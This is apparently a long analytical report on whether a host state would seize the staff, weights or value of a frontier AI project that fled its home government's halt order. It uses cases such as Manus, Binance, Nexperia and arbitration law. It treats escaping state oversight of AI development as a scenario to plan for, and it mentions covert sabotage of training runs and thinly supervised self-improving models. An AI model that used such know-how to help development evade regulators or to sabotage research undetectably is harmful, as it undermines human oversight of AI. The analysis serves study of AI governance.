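Residence permits give a host further control over foreigners. Under the sponsorship system common in the Gulf, a foreign worker's right to live in the country depends on their employer. Until 2021, Saudi Arabia also required most foreign workers to get their employer's consent before leaving the country. If the state owns shares in the project or can pressure its managers, it can decide who keeps a permit. Most foreigners who lose one go home, but a researcher whose home state wants to prosecute them may have nowhere to go.

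### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the subject, gives foreigners and citizens alike the right to leave a country. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads the exceptions narrowly, though they look wide enough to cover an AI researcher. Its General Comment No. 27 (1999) requires a restriction to be proportionate and the least intrusive way of achieving its purpose. It gives the example of a person unlawfully prevented from leaving merely for holding "State secrets". A host that kept a researcher only because of what she knew would be doing almost exactly that, so it would probably give another reason, such as an unpaid tax bill.

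The treaty does not bind China, which signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, or Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which have not joined. Even where it applies, a person can complain to the committee only if the state has accepted a separate protocol, and normally only after trying the local courts. The committee cannot enforce its findings. The right to leave is therefore most useful to a researcher when another government is willing to insist on it. Investment treaties protect a company's assets and offer even less help to an employee stopped at the airport.

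### Manus and the founders who went back

In 2026, China forced the reversal of Meta's purchase of an AI company that had already left the country, and it used exit bans while doing so. The company, a Beijing start-up called Butterfly Effect, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding and market research, and it runs on Western models rather than one of its own, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). In July 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices, moved to Singapore, and reincorporated its parent company there. Crellin writes that this let it avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on taking intellectual property and capital abroad. Nobody had ordered the company to stop work, but like a sheltered project, it had moved to avoid a government's rules.

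On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and said there would be no continuing Chinese ownership. According to Chambers, the deal on its face took place outside China, since the buyer was American and the company that ran Manus was Singaporean.

In March 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing: Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, who both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report described in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

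On 27 April, the commission prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported block of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law, but by June it had cut Manus staff off from its internal data and told its own employees to move their work off the product, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Manus's founders were exploring ways to raise about $1 billion for a buyback, even though its investors had already received their money from Meta.

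RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, the Portuguese broadcaster's account of Financial Times reporting, gives the terms agreed by August. Management and most of the former investors would buy Manus back at roughly the price Meta had paid, but the American fund Benchmark would not take part. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, would buy most of Benchmark's stake and become the largest shareholder, though with a minority holding. Beijing planned to lift the travel bans, and its regulators had assured Manus that they would leave its business alone once they were satisfied with the reversal.

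Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again and that its founding team would stay in charge, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Both founders attended a product launch in Singapore later that month, according to *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, an AFP story published by Boursorama. On 8 October, the company announced more than $500 million of new funding. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, put the company's value at $4 billion and confirmed that China had lifted both exit bans. Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that Chinese capital now dominated the company's ownership.

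China, the home state, did all of this to people who had gone back. None of the reports describes Singapore, the host, as restricting anyone. The episode is therefore strong evidence that returning is dangerous, but it is almost no evidence of how a host behaves. It does show how few people a state needs to hold. Chinese officials kept two founders from leaving for about five or six months, and a finished $2 billion sale was undone even though the company's offices and main legal entity were in another country. The exit bans were probably not the only pressure, since some of the investors who had sold to Meta were Chinese and had other business to protect.

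Manus also kept most of its value. RTP reported that annual recurring revenue would probably stay above $300 million after the separation. The new valuation was twice Meta's price, although the researcher Lizzi Lee warned in Lianhe Zaobao against comparing a valuation on paper with a cash purchase. Stefanie Kam, a researcher in Singapore, described the outcome as a restructuring that tied the company more closely to Beijing. A state can keep much more of a company's value by changing its owners and leaving its founders in charge than by sending in its own managers. A host could try the same with a sheltered project.

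### Employees held to put pressure on a company

Nigeria has held a foreign company's employees during a dispute with that company. In early 2024, the government accused Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, of operating without a licence, evading tax and helping to launder more than $26 billion in untraceable funds, according to Channels Television's *Binance Vs Nigeria* (2026). Officials also blamed trading on the exchange for the rapid fall of Nigeria's currency, the naira.

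In February 2024, two Binance executives flew to Abuja for talks. Tigran Gambaryan, an American, ran the company's work on financial crime, and Nadeem Anjarwalla managed its business in Africa. Nigerian officials took their passports and held the two men in a guesthouse. The Financial Times reported that the government wanted details of Binance's hundred biggest users in the country and six months of transaction records. The New York Times reported that Binance had also received a demand for $150 million in cryptocurrency, which the government denied. Anjarwalla escaped in March, and the authorities moved Gambaryan to a prison in April.

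Nigeria got some of what it wanted. Binance stopped trading in naira in March 2024. That June, prosecutors dropped both men from the tax case, leaving Binance as the only defendant, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: Alleged Tax Evasion* (2026). In October, they dropped the remaining charges against Gambaryan, citing his health and diplomatic considerations, and he flew home after eight months. Binance asked to settle the tax case in March 2026, and allAfrica reported that July that the two sides were still negotiating. A separate civil suit, in which the tax service demands about $79.5 billion, was still unresolved that spring.

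Detaining the Binance executives seems to have achieved little that an ordinary prosecution could not, and it somewhat damaged Nigeria's reputation. Channels Television quotes an analyst who said that some people abroad called the detentions a "kidnapping", and reports warnings that they could discourage technology investment. Nigeria maintained that it was enforcing its laws. Binance had few assets in the country, so the government had little else to hold.

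Mali had more success in a tax dispute with a mining company. In November 2024, it detained Terence Holohan, chief executive of the Australian gold company Resolute Mining, and two colleagues who had come to the capital to discuss the tax claims. Resolute called the claims unsubstantiated but agreed less than two weeks later to pay $160 million, and Mali released the men after the first $80 million. The company had a working mine to protect and could afford the sum.

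A sheltered project would be in a position closer to Resolute's than to Binance's, because its data centre is in the host country. The host could also ask for something easier to hand over than money. A director whose colleague was detained could end the matter in an afternoon by authorizing a copy of the weights, and the project would keep its own copy. The project could make this harder by ensuring that nobody in the host country can release the weights alone. That would protect the weights better than the staff, since the host might keep the staff in detention while it pressured the people abroad who held the keys.

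### Researchers whose home state wants them back

American officials and members of Congress pressed Nigeria to release Gambaryan. A team that had fled a halt order might have no government willing to press for its release. International law gives a state the right to protect its citizens abroad but no duty to do so, and the International Court of Justice held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970) that the state alone decides whether to act. The home state might decide that the fugitives deserved to be detained, or privately tell the host that it would not object.

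The home state can also revoke the staff's passports. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld the government's power to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents abroad. The United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, after he leaked files from the National Security Agency. Snowden had flown from Hong Kong to Moscow, could not continue his journey, and spent more than a month in the airport's transit area before Russia gave him asylum. He has lived in Russia ever since. Because the United States had revoked his passport, Russia did not need an exit ban to keep him there.

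Extradition gives the host another threat. If the home state asks for a researcher, the host can refuse and earn her gratitude, or it can leave the request undecided and remind her of it whenever she talks about resigning. Many extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and breaking a foreign halt order might not be a crime in a host country that had welcomed the project. But the researcher would be relying on that host's courts to rule that way. Travel to third countries would also be risky, since some would arrest her at the home state's request.

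All of this depends on how angry the home state is and whom it blames. A government might prosecute the directors and leave junior engineers alone. It might also realize that revoking passports strengthens the host, and instead offer the staff immunity and safe passage home. That offer would probably protect them more than any clause in the project's contract with the host, because the host would know that harsh treatment could drive them to leave.

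Nationality also matters because some of the team would probably hold passports from countries other than the home state. A French or Indian researcher could ask their own government for help even if the United States had revoked the chief executive's passport. A host that wanted to hold people quietly would start with those who had no other government to ask for help.

### Whether held researchers work well

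Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on by working together and cannot fully put into instructions. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded from published papers alone. The successful laboratories had been in contact with someone who had already built the laser.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes a similar argument about the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium design from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949, taking longer than the original project had. A uranium shortage explains part of that delay, so the case is weaker evidence for the argument than it first seems.

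A host can run stolen weights without this kind of knowledge, but needs it to train a successor, because someone has to judge which experiments should get chips and notice when a training run is going wrong before it has used a month of computing.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the effects of losing staff to Nazi dismissals and losing buildings to Allied bombing on university science departments in Germany and Austria. Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage persisted in the long run. Losing a tenth of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. On that evidence, a host should worry more about its staff than its data centre. But a frontier AI team can do very little without chips, whereas a science department in the 1930s could work with modest equipment.

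A host can keep researchers in the country without continuing to use their knowledge. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union moved German rocket specialists to an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, asked them for designs while telling them little about its own work, and sent them home in the 1950s.

Prisoners can do excellent work. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2, one of the better Soviet bombers of the Second World War, while a prisoner of the secret police. But officials can test whether an aircraft meets its specification, and AI research is much harder to check from outside. A researcher could deliberately choose a slightly worse learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step changes the model), and the disappointing model that might result could look like an honest failure. To tell the difference, the host would need a second team of capable researchers,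 which would reduce its need for the first.

Milder restrictions may do much less damage. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 two months after Bloomberg reported China's travel curbs on AI staff. This is weak evidence, because the report named Alibaba and DeepSeek rather than Moonshot, and much of the work on K3 was presumably done earlier. The Straits Times warned that the curbs could make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit and keep people, and could push ambitious engineers abroad early in their careers. A sheltered team would probably resent such rules more, because most of its members would be foreigners who had already moved countries once over a government order.

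If researchers held against their will produce 60 percent of the value that willing ones would (φ = 0.6), a patient host (δ = 0.9) would need 64 percent of the project's yearly value to prefer keeping its word. That is nearly twice what the founders in the earlier example could pay. Each increase of 0.1 in φ would raise the required share by nine percentage points. A project is therefore safer with staff who can easily leave, even though its investors might prefer staff who can't.

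### How much of the research the models can do

A host that copied the model might hope to have it do the researchers' work. Developers have begun to publish measures of how much of their own research AI does, and the numbers rose quickly in 2026.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

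OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

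Independent checks are fewer and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the agents failed at interpreting the results and judging their quality, which is where a host without researchers would most need help.

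These measures can't be read directly as φ, because the remaining human work may hold up everything else. Suppose that a host keeps the model and the chips but only a tenth of the researchers, that models do a fraction *a* of the research without help, and that the project's value follows the pace of its research. Under a common assumption in economics (Cobb–Douglas production, in which every task matters and a shortage in one partly slows the whole), research continues at

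φ = 0.1^(1−a)

of its old pace. The table shows what this implies for a patient host.

| Research that models do without help (a) | Surviving share (φ) | Smallest share that deters capture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 19% |
| 26% | 18% | 26% |
| 50% | 32% | 38% |
| 80% | 63% | 67% |

The founders in the earlier example could pay about a third, so in this calculation the deal fails once models do roughly 41 percent of the research on their own.

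Anthropic's 26 percent would put φ at about 18 percent, which would still leave room for a deal. Since people supervised the work, the fraction done without help was smaller, and φ was probably closer to 10 percent. OpenAI's intern suggests a similarly low φ, because a system that needs a person to choose its tasks, and often to correct it partway through, would leave a host with few researchers well short of the old pace. People decided what the code should do and whether to use it, so the 80 percent figure for code is weak evidence of what would happen without them. It would put φ at 63 percent if writing code were the whole of research. The result from Kirgis and colleagues points to a very low φ for new ideas, though a host could probably keep an existing method running.

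The host would also have to supervise the models, which OpenAI had trouble doing before its September pause, even with all its staff. A ministry that had driven away the researchers and set the captured model to improve itself would be running the same kind of system with fewer people able to notice when something went wrong. A careful government would see that as a reason to keep the team, though an impatient one might not think of it.

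The trend is worse for the project than the present level. If the share of research that Claude leads kept rising by about four percentage points a month, as it did between February and August, it would pass 41 percent around the end of 2026. That share would still include supervised work, so the real threshold would come later, and six months is a short period to extrapolate from. OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI succeeded and a host could copy such a system, φ would approach 1 and the host would have little use for the staff, whether they were willing or held.

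A host could follow this without a spy inside the project. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their measures, and a minister could reasonably assume that a sheltered team near the frontier was not far behind.

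## Whether law, insurance or reputation would restrain a host

If AI systems come to do most of the research, a host will have less reason to keep the project's staff happy. It might still leave the project alone for fear of a damages award, sanctions or the loss of other investors. Ordinary foreign companies depend on the same deterrents, and governments have seized enough of those companies to show when the deterrents fail.

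### How often governments seize foreign companies

The count of 1,535 firms that lost their holdings in 1960–76 comes from Kobrin's *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (1980). The count covers formal expropriations, forced sales, takeovers outside the law and contract renegotiations that ended in a change of owner. Thomas and Worrall quote Kobrin as concluding that only a small minority of countries took foreign companies wholesale for ideological reasons, and that the others used seizure as one of several ways to control investors. A host that can get a copy of the model by asking may see no need to seize the company.

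Of the more than 300 governments that held power in 79 developing countries at some time between 1960 and 1985, 28 accounted for 62 percent of the seizures. A project with a choice of hosts could avoid countries with a record of frequent seizures, though it couldn't know who would be governing its host in five years.

Large seizures nearly stopped after 1978, but governments kept breaking promises to foreigners. Tomz and Wright compared expropriations with defaults on debts to private foreign lenders from 1929 to 2004 and found that the two alternated in waves. Defaults were most common in the 1930s and the 1980s. Expropriations peaked in the 1970s, with smaller surges in the 1960s and around 2004.

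The alternating waves of expropriation and default suggest that banks and mining companies judge a government separately. If cheating one kind of investor ruined a government's name with every kind, a government that meant to cheat would default and expropriate together, since doing both would hurt its reputation no more than doing one. Tomz and Wright offer another explanation. Foreign money arrived mostly as direct investment before the 1970s wave of expropriations and mostly as loans before the 1980s wave of defaults, so governments may have taken whichever was available. Over the long run, though, the two kinds of breach do go together. Nearly 70 percent of the countries had committed either both or neither, a pattern with less than a one in 1,000 probability of arising by chance. A project choosing a host should probably look at how the country has treated its lenders, even if it has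 never seized a company.

In a Bank of Canada working paper, *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, Hajzler and Rosborough (2016) count 162 acts of expropriation in 44 developing countries from 1990 to 2014. One act covers all the forced transfers in a single industry, country and year. That is about six acts a year, compared with 23 a year in a count for 1960–85 that used the same unit. Venezuela committed almost a quarter of the recent acts. About 44 percent were in resource industries and 11 percent in public utilities. The number of acts broadly followed mineral and energy prices, which Hajzler and Rosborough take as a sign of opportunism. Another 92 developing countries in their data seized nothing.

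An AI project's value could jump the way oil prices do, so the link with prices is a bad sign for it. These figures are otherwise a poor guide to its chances, because no count includes a company like it and most investors in the 92 quiet countries had nothing an army would want.

Russia has taken control of several foreign-owned businesses since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That year, presidential decrees moved the Sakhalin-1 and Sakhalin-2 oil and gas projects, in which ExxonMobil and Shell held stakes, into new Russian companies. A decree of April 2023 allowed the state to place the assets of owners from "unfriendly" countries under temporary management, which left the owners with legal title but not control. Moscow applied it first to the Russian assets of two energy companies, Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper, and then to the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg.

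Russia presented these measures as retaliation for Western governments' treatment of Russian assets. A sheltered project would face little risk of seizure as retaliation, because seizing a company that its home state wanted to stop would hardly punish that state. But Russia also had little new Western investment left to deter, and the same might be true of a state willing to shelter such a project.

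### The Dutch takeover of Nexperia

Law-bound democracies also take control of foreign-owned technology firms. Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and household electronics, is based in the Netherlands and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister used an emergency law from 1952 against it. The government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited "serious governance shortcomings" and a risk that Nexperia's products would be unavailable in an emergency, and said normal production could continue.

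A week later, in October, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run, suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Nexperia's non-Chinese executives had asked the court for an inquiry. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, carmakers including Honda had to halt some production.

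The minister suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension a constructive step after talks with the Chinese authorities. Nexperia still has to tell the ministry about certain transfers, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

The court did not follow the minister, and in February 2026 it ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. In November 2026 it told Wingtech to withdraw certain claims it had brought in China, with penalties of up to €300 million, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Meanwhile, the officials the court had appointed to run Nexperia were asking investors whether they wanted a majority or minority stake, according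 to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese operations and a minority share of the rest, which it calls an expropriation (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). The officials deny planning to divide the company.

Whether this is expropriation is open to dispute. The Dutch state never took the shares, and the court had reasons that any shareholder might recognise, including indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. Nexperia is suing its owner for $2 billion. For Wingtech, though, the practical effect has been close to a seizure. It has had no access to the systems of Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China since September 2025, so its auditor declined to approve its 2025 accounts.

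A sheltered project should worry most about how the court became involved. Some of the company's own managers asked a judge to remove the owner's representative, so the host did not have to send anyone in. A team that had moved countries under pressure would surely include people who thought the founders were running it badly, and a host with respectable courts could take their side.

### Treaties and arbitration

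In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. Most such treaties let an investor bring a claim against the host before independent arbitrators without going through the investor's own government. Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which the World Bank set up in 1966. Investors began 66 disputes of this kind in the 1990s and 785 between 2000 and 2015.

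*Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (Akhtaruzzaman, Berg and Hajzler, 2017) reports that the number of treaties grew tenfold between 1990 and 2009. Because expropriations increased over much of the same period, it concludes that contracts with sovereign states remain difficult to enforce. Many governments have since moved away from clauses that let investors sue them.

ICSID's member states must enforce its money awards as if their own courts had made them. But they don't have to let a winner take embassies, warships or other property that state immunity protects, and Thomas and Worrall note that ICSID cannot extract more than a host is willing to pay. The shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos began their case, outside ICSID, in 2005 and won about $50 billion in 2014. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, but the shareholders still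 had to find Russian assets they could seize.

To bring a claim against its host, a sheltered project would need an investment treaty that covered it. The United States has no investment treaty with India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. A company can get around this by holding its shares through a company in a country that does have one, if it acts early enough. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia over plain cigarette packaging because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when it could already foresee the dispute.

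ICSID does not hear claims from individuals who hold the host state's nationality. A founder whose home state had revoked her passport might accept one from the host and so lose the right to bring a claim at ICSID.

The project's other shareholders may have a better case than its founders. Tribunals have generally allowed minority shareholders to sue under their own countries' treaties for losses in the value of their shares. A Dutch or Korean fund that invested after the move would not have fled any government, and its own government would have no reason to disown it.

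### Lawful investments and clean hands

Many treaties cover only investments made in accordance with the law, which normally means the host's law. In 2006, a tribunal refused to hear a claim by Inceysa, a Spanish company that had lied about its finances to win a contract in El Salvador. A project that broke an American order but complied with all of the host's rules would probably meet the legality requirement.

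The project's claim against the host could fail if the project broke local law during the move, for example by making a false customs declaration for the chips. Even then, the host might struggle to use the breach as a defence. In 2007, the tribunal in a case that the German airport operator Fraport brought against the Philippines remarked that a government should not be able to do so if it had knowingly overlooked the violation and endorsed the investment. A letter endorsing the project from a minister who knew how the chips had arrived would therefore be worth keeping.

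A host can also find later that its original agreement was illegal. India cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas in 2011, citing national security, and Devas and its investors won their arbitrations. Indian courts then ordered Devas liquidated on the ground that the original contract had been a fraud.

The broader "clean hands" argument holds that someone who has behaved wrongfully in a matter cannot ask a court for help with it, whatever the treaty provides. The law on this is unsettled. The Yukos tribunal declined to treat clean hands as a general principle of international law, though it cut the damages by a quarter because Yukos had contributed to its own losses. The International Court of Justice observed in a 2023 case between Iran and the United States that it had never accepted the doctrine as part of customary law or as a general principle.

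Other tribunals have denied relief to claimants because of their own wrongdoing. In 2014, arbitrators found that Indonesia had treated a Saudi banker, Hesham Al-Warraq, unfairly, but they awarded him nothing because he had broken Indonesian banking law and the treaty required investors to respect the host's laws. In *World Duty Free v. Kenya* (2006), a company lost its claim because it had obtained its contract by bribing Kenya's president. The arbitrators ruled for Kenya even though its president had taken the bribe, because they held that bribery is contrary to the public policy of practically every country.

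So much depends on whether breaking a halt order is that kind of wrong. No tribunal appears to have ruled on an investor that fled an order of its home state. One country's order would probably not be enough, because states don't usually enforce each other's regulations, and many would see the halt as a policy they had chosen not to adopt. If most states, including the host, had signed a treaty against large training runs, the project would have a much weaker case. But the host would also have broken the treaty by sheltering the project, and arbitrators might refuse to help either side.

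Many newer treaties give the host a simpler defence, because they let a state take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security. A host would have a strong case for applying this exception to a frontier AI model.

Arbitrators usually award money and rarely order a state to return property. The sum would normally reflect the project's market value, which the home state's sanctions might already have reduced.

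Suppose that the project from the earlier example is seized and claims $10 billion, that there is a 40 percent chance of the host ever paying, and that payment takes six years. The expected cost today to a patient host (δ = 0.9) is $2.1 billion, less than the $13.5 billion penalty needed in that example for a 10 percent tax to deter capture. For an impatient host (δ = 0.5), it is about $60 million. These odds are invented, but a claimant with a disputed legal status would probably face worse ones.

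Wingtech has no such problem, but it has also had a slow start. According to *A Crash Foretold*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration law blog, it has reportedly filed a notice of arbitration under the treaty between China and the Netherlands. Wingtech puts its losses at more than $8 billion. In Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*, the lawyer Onno Hennis calls full compensation unlikely, because expropriation is hard to prove and the Dutch state can argue that the court, not the minister, caused the damage.

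### Political risk insurance

Investors can also insure against seizure. The United States sells such policies through its International Development Finance Corporation, and the World Bank sells them through its Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA). Private insurers, many of them at Lloyd's of London, compete with both.

The American agency would be very unlikely to insure a company against the consequences of defying the American government. MIGA covers investments in developing member countries, but only if the host approves them and they comply with its laws. A sheltered project might meet those conditions, but the United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder and could object. A private insurer would ask about the project's legal position before quoting a price. Its policy would probably exclude losses caused by the client's own lawbreaking and suspend payment if sanctions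 forbade it. Most large insurers do too much business in dollars to ignore American sanctions.

If the project did find insurance, the policy would pay for the building and the chips, up to a limit that seldom exceeds a few billion dollars on the private market. It probably wouldn't pay for a secret copy of the weights, because the project would still own everything it had before. A claim might also fail if the founders had signed the company away under pressure, as HavenCo's remaining founder did.

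Insurance compensates the investor, but it restrains the host only if the host would not want to cheat the insurer. Thomas and Worrall, writing when MIGA was new, suggested that poorer countries might press each other not to expropriate because they contribute to its funds, but they expected the effect to be marginal. A private insurer has no such influence. Its policy could even embolden the host, if ministers reasoned that the founders would get their money back.

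### Home-state pressure and the Sri Lankan oil companies

A company's home government can sometimes put pressure on a host state that a tribunal can't. After Argentina seized a majority stake in the oil company YPF from Spain's Repsol in 2012, Spain said it would restrict fuel imports from Argentina, and the European Parliament called for the suspension of Argentina's tariff concessions, as Hajzler and Rosborough recount. Two years later, Argentina settled with Repsol for $5 billion in bonds, about half of what the company had demanded.

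Wingtech has had even more help from China, whose export ban came before the minister's retreat. Since then, Wingtech has sued in Dongguan under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Avcioglu, *Chinese chip firm Wingtech files lawsuit against Nexperia Netherlands over control dispute*, 2026). In September 2026, a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, ITEC (China Daily, *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026). The two governments agreed in July to encourage a negotiated settlement (MLex, *China, Netherlands support talks to resolve Nexperia-Wingtech dispute*, 2026). None of this had returned control to Wingtech by mid-November, so a powerful home state guarantees less than one might expect. China's pressure did get the ministerial order suspended within two months, which no arbitrator could have done.

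A sheltered project's home state would be more likely to freeze the project's assets than the host's assets. Its hostility to the project also makes the host's promises less credible. Investors are willing to invest more when their home state can punish a seizure, so an honest host benefits from that threat. Without it, the host has to persuade the project by other means.

Punishing a host can also provoke further seizures. In 1962, after Brazil nationalized a telephone company without promptly agreeing on compensation, the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment. It required the president to suspend aid to any country that seized American property and failed within six months to meet its obligations under international law, as the US government understood them. The United States invoked it only once, in 1963, against Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which had nationalized American oil companies'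 petrol distribution facilities the year before. With the aid already gone, the government had nothing further to lose, and it responded by nationalizing almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities, according to Thomas and Worrall, who take the story from a 1980 study by Akinsanya.

Similar experiences in Peru and Bolivia persuaded Washington that aid sanctions endangered American property as much as they protected it, and it had effectively dropped the amendment by 1973. In Sri Lanka, the sanction failed to deter the ministers it was aimed at, but it gave their successors a reason to settle. A new government came to power in 1965 and agreed to pay compensation, and American aid resumed.

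A sheltered project would be in a worse position than the oil companies were, because its home state would probably punish the host for taking it in, long before any seizure. By the time the host considered capture, its relationship with the home state would already be bad, and treating the project badly would bring no further penalty. The home state might even offer to lift its sanctions if the host closed the project and sent the founders home. If that offer was worth one year of the project's value, it would raise the share a patient host needs by 10 percentage points, whereas a penalty of the same size would lower it by the same amount.

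To avoid this, a home state would have to keep some penalties in reserve, for example by threatening much heavier sanctions if the host used the model for its army. That would protect the weights from one kind of misuse but do little for the founders.

### What a bad name costs

A host that wants more foreign investment has a reason not to seize a project's weights or staff, whatever the project's legal position. Akhtaruzzaman and colleagues studied 83 developing economies from the mid-1980s onwards and found that a reduction of one standard deviation in expropriation risk went with 72 percent more foreign direct investment. No other institutional feature they examined mattered as much, though several earlier studies found that corruption or the burden of regulation mattered more. The figure is a correlation between investment and a consultancy's risk ratings, so it doesn't show what a single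 seizure would do.

It can still give a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose a country receives $20 billion of foreign investment a year and gains 10 cents from each dollar. If a seizure raised its perceived risk by one standard deviation, the same relationship would imply 42 percent less investment, costing the country about $0.84 billion a year. A patient host would value that loss at $8.4 billion if the damage is permanent and $1.5 billion if it halves every year. In the earlier example, the host stood to gain $13.5 billion more from capture than from a 10 percent tax, so reputation would not protect the project in either case.

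A country that receives $100 billion a year in foreign investment (Singapore receives more) would lose $42 billion if the damage lasted, which would easily deter it, or $7.6 billion if the damage faded. Large, open economies are therefore the safest hosts. They also have the most trade and banking ties for an angry home state to threaten, but they are probably the least willing to take a fugitive project.

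Other investors might not draw the conclusion this calculation assumes. A minister could tell them that the company was an outlaw and that banks and car makers had nothing to fear. The alternating waves of default and expropriation suggest that some would believe him. The investors most likely to be frightened would be other AI developers thinking of fleeing, and a host that expected no more such developers would lose nothing by deterring them. If the host copied the weights in secret, other investors would not find out.

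Reputation would also restrain a host less the more it stood to gain. A government that expected the model to win it a war would consider a few years of weaker investment a small loss.

### Corrupt hosts and secret contracts

The host's own laws and courts could protect the project better than a tribunal abroad. Hajzler and Rosborough tested whether countries that treat investors better seize less. They compared the number of seizures with two ratings by the consultancy PRS Group, one for protection of foreign investors' contracts and one for corruption at the top of government.

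The paper's introduction and estimates show that stronger investor protections went with less expropriation under very corrupt governments, although its abstract misleadingly reports the opposite. The paper reverses the protection rating, so a high number means weak protection. It estimates that where corruption is at 5 on a scale of 6, each additional point of investment risk on the reversed 12-point scale roughly doubles the expected number of seizures. Where corruption is below average, the strength of protection makes no clear difference.

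One explanation for the pattern is what happens after a corrupt government falls. A company pays an official for generous terms that the public never sees. A later government finds out, or says it has, and takes the assets back. Before Bolivia nationalized its petroleum industry, its president declared that many contracts of earlier governments were "illegal and unconstitutional". Guinea took back iron ore rights from the mining company BSGR in 2013 amid allegations that the company had bribed people close to the country's former dictator.

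A sheltered project could look corrupt even if it had bribed no one, because it would have negotiated quickly and in private and would pay low taxes on a business that had since become very valuable. In Hajzler and Rosborough's model, seizure is most likely when the public's share is low, especially before the first payments arrive. This counts against Thomas and Worrall's contract with delayed payments. To an opposition politician in year two, the delay would look like a giveaway obtained through bribery.

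Publishing the contract would remove much of that suspicion. It would also show the home state which ministries, banks and power companies had helped the project, and so whom to sanction.

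## Whether fear of capture would keep a project at home

A tribunal or insurer is unlikely to rescue a sheltered project, so its founders would have to give the host enough of the project's value each year that the host preferred keeping the deal to seizing the project. Whether fear of capture keeps the founders at home depends largely on how much value they would have left.

### What the project would keep

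The host needs a share of at least 1 − δ(1−φ) of the project's yearly value V, where δ is its discount factor and φ is the share of the value that survives capture. The project keeps the rest, δ(1−φ)V, every year. If the founders discount the future at the same rate as the host, their side of the deal is worth

δ(1−φ)V × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = δ(1−φ)V/(1−δ).

Suppose V is $10 billion and leaving costs the project $20 billion, mostly from buying new chips and buildings but also from losing investors and abandoning research. Both figures are illustrative, because nobody has priced such a move.

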